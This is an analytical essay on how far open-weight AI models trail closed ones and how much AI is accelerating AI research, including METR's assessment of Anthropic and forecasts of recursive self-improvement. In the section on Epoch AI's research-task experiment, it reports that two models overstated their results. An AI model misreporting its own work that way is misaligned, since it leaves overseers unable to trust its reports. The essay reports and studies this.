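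These are real measurements, but of users' preferences. On tests with right and wrong answers, the best open models of 2026 were mostly two to eight months behind the best public closed models, and the lag depended more on the test than on the date. The lag probably shrank between 2023 and early 2025. Since then it has mostly gone up and down with new releases.

### What the votes on Chatbot Arena measure

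On Chatbot Arena, a user types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena then finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess,

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A) ÷ 400))

where A and B are the models' scores. If the open model has a score of 1,200, a lead of 8.04% is 96.5 points, and the closed model should win about 64% of the votes. A lead of 1.70% is 20.4 points, which means winning 53%. The percentages themselves mean little, because an Elo scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would leave the predicted votes unchanged but turn 8.04% into 4.4%.

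Users had clearly come to rate the two models almost equally. But a vote can only reflect a difference that the user notices. Suppose the closed model gives a noticeably better answer to 28% of questions and users vote at random on the rest. It then wins 28% + 36% = 64% of the votes. If it is noticeably better on only 6%, it wins 53%. That drop could happen just because both models now answer everyday questions well, even if the closed model is still as far ahead on hard ones. Tone, length and layout can decide the vote when both answers are acceptable, and people often can't tell which answer to a hard question is right.

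The first model's lead over the tenth on the leaderboard also shrank, from 11.9% to 5.4%, so some of the convergence was not specific to open models.

Harder tests showed a much larger gap at about the same time. In a February 2025 comparison by Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1 was 20 percentage points ahead of the best downloadable model on the science test GPQA Diamond and 29 points ahead on MATH Level 5, a set of competition math problems.

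### A gap in points and a lag in months

Another measure of the gap is how long ago a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. This lag can stay the same while the gap in points changes a great deal. In the invented example below, the open model always scores what the closed model scored six months earlier.

| Month | Closed model | Open model | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
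| 6 | 73% | 50% | 23 points | 6 months |
| 12 | 88% | 73% | 15 points | 6 months |
| 18 | 95% | 88% | 7 points | 6 months |
| 24 | 98% | 95% | 3 points | 6 months |

When a benchmark saturates, the score gap between open and closed models can almost vanish even though the open model is as far behind in time as before. Something like this happened on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. RedMonk (2026) notes that DeepSeek's open model had effectively matched Claude Sonnet's score of about 96% by late 2024. A tie that close to the maximum is weak evidence of how the two models compare on harder mathematics.

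The lag in months between open and closed models becomes unstable when the best closed models stop improving. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no model beat that until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in March 2024. An open model that scored 126.2 in July 2024 would have been 16 months behind, but one that scored 126.5 would have been four months behind. That 0.3-point difference is much smaller than the error in either score.

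### Epoch AI's estimates

According to TIME, Epoch AI found in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind. It estimated the lag at 3.5 months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

The large drop between the first two estimates, from "a year" to "3.5 months", came at least partly from a change of method, so it can't be treated as a measure of progress. Epoch AI's first report noted that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 16 months to match GPT-4. In the October 2025 analysis, which used the ECI, Llama had no lag because it was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of the time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a third scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, and puts Llama 71 days behind at its release. The 16 months run from the release of GPT-4, while the other two lags depend on the best closed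 model that Llama could match.

The two later estimates both use the ECI, but the first averages over almost three years and the second over the first five months of 2026. They also use slightly different rules for when an open model has caught up. Bogaart and colleagues describe the gap as widening slightly, but the lag may not have changed, because the 90% interval for the October estimate runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months.

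Both estimates may also be too short. In both, an open model has caught up once its score isn't significantly worse than the closed model's. Noisy scores make that standard easier to meet, so a model with few test results can seem closer than it is. When Epoch AI required the open model to score strictly higher, the 2026 lag rose from four months to six. The average gap of 8 ECI points fits the longer lag better, since it equals about 6.2 months of progress at 15.5 points a year, the rate since April 2024.

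Epoch AI also notes that it can only compare public models, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. Counting from the end of training would therefore add almost four months to some lags. But such delays aren't new, as OpenAI held back GPT-4 for 218 days.

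### Government evaluations and private tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, NIST, runs its own tests of Chinese models, the best of which are mostly open-weight. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of two months.

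The size of the difference depended on the test. CAISI hasn't published the tasks in PortBench, a test it built in which a model rewrites a program in another language. It also used a version of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, that isn't public.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 100% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74% | 81% | 73% |
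| PortBench (software, private) | 44% | 78% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 79% | No result |

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) placed GLM-5.2, the leading open model when it was released in June, level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. By CAISI's measure, the lag fell from eight months to six between April and June. But *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, puts V4 Pro 2.2 months behind and GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind. The two sets of estimates differ by a factor of two to four for the same models, and they also differ on whether the lag was growing or shrinking.

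In hacking, open models can be only months behind closed ones and still be much less capable. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for previous open models. But in April, two closed models had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen, and GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, CAISI measured a score of 21% for GLM-5.2, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A lag can be measured only for levels that open models have already reached, so nobody can yet say how long they will take to close that gap.

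The next Chinese release revived the claim that the gap had closed. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported in July that the new model from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, had "all but erased" the US lead. It relied on an Arena ranking, this time for front-end coding, which covers the visible part of websites and apps. Within a week, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the newest closed models. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Kimi K3 may well have been excellent at building websites and mediocre at hacking, and neither result measures AI capability in general.

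### Distillation and tuning to benchmarks

Open models stay fairly close to closed ones even though many of their developers have far less compute. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on at least some benchmarks with a fraction of OpenAI's training compute. One possible reason is distillation, which means training on a stronger model's output.

Distillation can have a large effect. DeepSeek used output from its reasoning model R1 to train a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, that model scores 136.4 on the ECI, compared with 127.5 for Meta's Llama 3.3 of the same size and 138.0 for R1. The gain of about 9 points is larger than the average gap between open and closed models.

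But DeepSeek had full access to R1, and a company trying to copy a rival's closed model doesn't have that kind of access. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, yet by Raschka's measure R1 was only 130 days behind the closed frontier when it came out. DeepSeek must have worked out much of the method itself. Distillation also doesn't easily explain how an open model can beat its closed rivals. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Cloutier and colleagues think distillation helps others replicate the leaders' advances, but they don't estimate how much of the catching up it explains.

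Moonshot chose those 35 benchmarks itself, which raises the other suspicion, that developers of open models tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch AI considers this a plausible reason why open models do worse on private benchmarks. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro are consistent with it, since the model trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public software test and by 34 on the private one.

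However, GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, has almost the same two scores as V4 Pro. Either OpenAI tuned its model to the public test just as much, or PortBench is better at separating the strongest models from the rest. DeepSeek also chose which results to publish, while CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance. Selective reporting could explain some of the difference between two months and eight, even if DeepSeek did no tuning. Tuning probably explains some of it too, but we can't tell how much from these scores.

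### Whether the lag has a trend

Cloutier and colleagues make the best case that the lag is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match each era's first leading closed model. That time roughly halved with each era. Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo after about 17 months, an updated R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months, and Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

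This trend has only three points, and the researchers chose the starting models by judgment. They picked Opus 4.5 to start the third era, although GPT-5.2 did better on their tests. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so starting the era with that model would make the last drop less than a third instead of almost half.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also implies convergence, but the result depends on its estimate of how fast closed models are improving. In its fit to METR's data, open models are about 4.4 months behind, and their time horizons double every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. METR's own estimates of the doubling time at the frontier are 3.6 to 4.3 months, which would eliminate most or all of the convergence.

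In June 2026, Dborin fitted a line to open models' lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026 (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, 2026). Dborin didn't take this projection very seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On that date, the best open model was 93 days behind by Raschka's measure. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that the same model was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index.

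*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported when Kimi K3.1 Pro launched in October that the model had already overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. When Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. The lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December only because 29 more days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, came out on 1 December and was 175 days behind.

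Raschka's figures for major open releases show no steady direction:

| Open model | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

Nathan Lambert, a prominent advocate of open models, writes in Interconnects that the gap is holding steady at about six months. That seems fair for the period since early 2025, though the exact number depends on the test.

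If open models stay the same number of months behind, the gap in ability grows when the frontier moves faster. The frontier rose about 4 ECI points every six months before April 2024, and has risen almost 8 every six months since. The gap in points can change quickly. Mozilla put it at 5 points on 1 September 2026, and over the next two and a half months GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 raised the top score among closed models by 11.5 points.

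## The claim that AI is speeding up AI research

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they estimated that AI had made them about 20% faster.

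A task that would have taken programmers 100 minutes without AI took them 119 minutes with it, but they thought it would have taken about 150 without it. They overestimated the time needed without AI by a factor of about 1.5, and so believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

The slowdown finding is out of date, and AI almost certainly speeds up AI research now. At Anthropic, capability scores have risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. That change is measured, but how much of it AI caused is a judgment based mostly on secret evidence. The more spectacular figures, such as the growth in code per engineer, don't measure how much AI speeds up research.

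### Why the trial is hard to repeat

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. The raw estimates suggested a modest speed-up, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) don't trust the results. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, they explain that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI.

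Suppose AI makes half of all developers three times as fast and the other half 10% faster. If the first half won't join the trial, it will find a speed-up of 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who signed up. Some developers now ran several agents at once, so METR couldn't reliably measure how long each task took them.

The first trial tested tools from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the best models had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks. By November 2026 the time horizon was about a working week, so a slowdown in early 2025 is weak evidence about current tools. The gap between what people believed and what happened is more relevant, since much of the later evidence is people's own estimates.

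### Counting code

Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It also said that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

The share of code written by AI can't show a change in speed. If an engineer spends an hour describing and checking a program that used to take an hour to write, the AI's share goes from zero to 100% but nobody has saved any time. Code per engineer is more informative, but it depends on how one counts. Anthropic had earlier reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, up from 2.5 times in late 2025 and 5.8 times in early 2026. If the newer figure used the same measure, output per person would have risen more than fivefold in one quarter, after rising by less than half in the quarter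 before. That is possible, but the two figures more likely count different code or different people.

AI can also increase the amount of code people write without much benefit. Kwa (2026) notes that in METR's first trial, developers' finished changes added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. People at METR also now generate code they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks. Writing code with AI is often fun, so researchers may do more of it than their research needs.

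Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives a figure for OpenAI that wordy code should distort less. It tracks how often contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merge code that Epoch AI classes as very high effort. They merged such code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later.

A fourfold rise in the frequency of these days means a much smaller rise in output. If each is worth five ordinary days, average output per day rises 22%, from 1.08 to 1.32 times that of an ordinary day. Codex is also a product, and improving it isn't the same as finding better ways to train models.

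### From code to research to capability

How much faster does a researcher get from producing eight times as much code? Kwa uses a standard formula from economics called Cobb-Douglas:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the middle of what people he asked found reasonable. If the amount of other work stays the same, research output rises by

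8^0.5 ≈ 2.83 times

Kwa finds that the answer hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for other work, such as designing experiments. If other work is a bottleneck, researchers will spend less time coding. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI makes coding much faster, about 23 times in one of his cases, which frees many hours for other work. If code can replace other work, they will spend more time coding, and a speed-up of 4.8 times is enough. The two cases give research gains of 2.75 and 2.91 times.

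Other assumptions affect the estimate more. If AI helps less with high-stakes code than with low-stakes code, the gain falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 times. If AI code is also 1.83 times as wordy, the gain falls to about 2 times. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5 times for coding agents alone, though he says some of his colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization:

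pace of software progress = (researchers' speed)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With research compute unchanged, 2.83 becomes 2.83^0.55, or 1.77.

One step remains, because capability also grows with training compute, which doesn't speed up when researchers do. Suppose training compute grows 5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency grew 3 times a year before AI helped. If capability rises with the logarithm of their product, its new pace relative to the old one is

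(ln 5 + 1.77 × ln 3) ÷ (ln 5 + ln 3) ≈ 1.31

The second column below makes less generous assumptions about the same eightfold rise in code.

| | Coding is half the job, and all the code is useful | Coding is a fifth of the job, and AI code is 1.83 times as wordy |
|---|---|---|
| Code output | 8 times | 8 times |
| Useful code | 8 times | 4.4 times |
| Researchers' speed | 2.83 times | 1.34 times |
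| Pace of software progress | 1.77 times | 1.18 times |
| Pace of capability | 1.31 times | 1.07 times |

An eightfold rise in code may therefore speed up capability growth by as little as 7%, too little to detect in a series of benchmark scores. The calculation leaves out any help AI gives with other work. If AI made that other work 1.3 times as productive, Kwa's 2.83 would become 3.22. The calculation would also give a larger result if efficiency was already growing more than threefold a year. If the 45-fold figure is taken at face value, the first column ends at 1.75 instead of 1.31. The code counts are therefore compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to a large one.

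### Estimates by staff and by models

Asking researchers directly avoids the problem of counting lines of code. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much longer the same tasks would have taken without it.

The speed-up on a task can differ greatly from the gain in value. If a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in half an hour that would have taken ten hours by hand, the speed-up is 20-fold. But if the chart is only worth an hour of the researcher's time, the gain in value is twofold. According to Kwa, METR's respondents reported that their uplift, or how much faster or better they work with AI than without it, was around 2 times.

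Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure in March 2026, a median of 4 times. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI is as useful to Anthropic as having all its technical employees do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. He considered that very unlikely and guessed, with low confidence, that the figure was about 1.55 times.

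METR has also objected to how Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. In a review that May, METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the framing, and because people answer such questions inaccurately. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

Anthropic has since tried to replace opinion with a regular measurement. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and they might overrate work by a similar model. A new version of the rater could also change the result even if the work stayed the same.

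If the rating method stayed the same, these are comparable measurements over time, and the rise is far too large to dismiss. But they measure who leads the work, not how much faster it gets done. A company can hand a quarter of its projects to an AI because it is cheaper, or because the staff are busy with more important projects, and gain less than that share suggests.

The series is also hard to extrapolate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extends it to Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and perhaps doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) A share can't exceed 100%, so its growth has to slow at some point, and two readings six months apart aren't enough to show where.

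### Two experiments on research tasks

Comparing two AI models avoids the problem with METR's second trial, because nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this method. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June.

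With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight:

8 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 1.8

This experiment is better evidence about speed than any count of code, because everyone did the same task and was randomly assigned a model. But it compares one AI with another, so the uplift over working without AI could be much larger. It also covers a single task with a clear score, and AI may help less when a researcher has to decide which problem to work on. Finally, it measures human hours, which can fall without the project finishing any sooner if an agent runs experiments while the participant does something else.

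Epoch AI tested something closer to research judgment in October 2026. It asked models to develop a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers, which the models hadn't seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Both models also overstated their results.

The two experiments don't conflict. Fable 5 made people much faster at a well-defined optimization problem but made almost no progress when it had to invent something by itself. A single invention is a very small sample, and a model that fails alone can still save a researcher weeks of programming. Epoch AI's test therefore shows a limit on automation but doesn't settle how fast research is moving when people direct it.

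### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the pace of research comes from a study that METR published on 5 November 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) explains that METR asked whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before, and how much of the change was due to AI.

The fullest public summary of the numbers is Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens.

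The measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's composite index. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how Anthropic combines scores for about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, with Epoch AI's public data. Few scores link the two sets, so a model's AECI isn't directly comparable with its public index score. As with the public index, analysts look for an acceleration by fitting a line with one bend.

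METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

Overall, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR chose these two numbers by judgment after seeing all the evidence, including some it couldn't publish, though people sometimes quote them as a confidence interval.

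Adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one can argue that scores jumped once, when Anthropic's large Mythos models arrived, and otherwise rose at the old pace. That argument is hard to maintain when the unreleased models are included.

### How METR attributed the acceleration to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. At 80%, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before if the overall speedup is the estimated 1.9 times, or about 1.3 times as fast if it is 1.4 times.

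The argument rests partly on ruling out other causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports, but METR thinks other factors contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. AI can't yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right, AI has mainly been making human researchers faster.

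Outsiders can't check the rest of the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would have been especially useful because they are closer to what researchers produce than benchmark scores are.

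The secrecy doesn't mean METR is wrong. It had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and it disclosed a possible conflict of interest. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also admitted that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions. But it says some of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers have no way to choose between them.

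Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. In August the company reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version of the same report, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but readers of the public version would have inferred a lower number.

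The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at roughly that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. A range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to show whether the company is above or below 2.

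### Other explanations for the acceleration

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024, suggests that Anthropic may simply have sped up later than OpenAI. It argues that the 2024 speed-up in the public composite index came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's models showed no such change that year. Anthropic's trend steepened in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. That speed-up might have had the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, because they weren't good enough yet.

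This would also help explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, whose earlier scores already contain OpenAI's speed-up. But Anthropic released a reasoning model in February 2025, and it is unclear why the benefit would have taken most of a year to appear. METR's 80% also refers to the current acceleration, and METR agrees that other factors contributed to its start.

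The size of the Mythos models is another possible explanation for the acceleration. By Anthropic's figures, the first Mythos model, Mythos Preview, scored 5.8 points above the old trend of 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model released later, was only about one point above the trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart with different selections of models and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. Under that fit, the acceleration is smaller but still substantial.

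A third doubt concerns the compute that researchers use for experiments, which is separate from the training compute METR ruled out. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers get faster has good reason to give them more compute, and that counting that extra compute brings AI's share below 50%.

Under Greenblatt's formula, if researchers' speed and their compute rise by the same factor, speed accounts for roughly 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% leaves about 44% for AI. But AI could also have caused the extra spending, by making experiments more worthwhile. In that case the two figures measure different things, and Tadepalli's matters more for someone considering limits on research compute.

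### Cotra's tenfold estimate

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she calls it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Anthropic had said in a filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and she thinks the company has already crossed it.

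Cotra reverses the earlier calculation to estimate how much faster researchers would have to work for capability to grow twice as fast. With no extra growth in training compute, software progress has to more than double, and she puts the factor at 2 to 3. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the factor would be 3.5 if efficiency used to grow threefold a year, and 2.7 if it used to grow tenfold. She assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, so researchers' speed has to rise by the square of her factor, or 4 to 9 times.

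Good ideas also get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. Cotra therefore raises her estimate of the speed-up to about 10x, with a lot of uncertainty. She pictures researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She adds that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12x.

Those reports are weak support because programmers judged their own speed so badly in 2025. The estimate is also far above the 2.5 times that Kwa derived from code output in the second quarter. Anthropic's later 45-fold figure would give 6.7 times by the same method. Researchers may well have sped up a lot since then, or the two models may give different results because neither is very good. Squaring the acceleration in software also magnifies errors. If the acceleration were 1.5 times instead of 2.5, the required speed-up would be 2.25 times instead of 6.25.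 If experiment compute had grown to twice what its old trend implied, the 6.25 would fall to about 3.1.

Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's estimate surprised some well-informed people, which is a reason to take it seriously even without the hidden evidence.

Cotra's larger worry is that each generation of models will speed up work on the next, and she says a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If that happens, Anthropic's scores should rise more and more steeply through 2027, whereas if nostalgebraist is right, they should keep rising at roughly the new pace.
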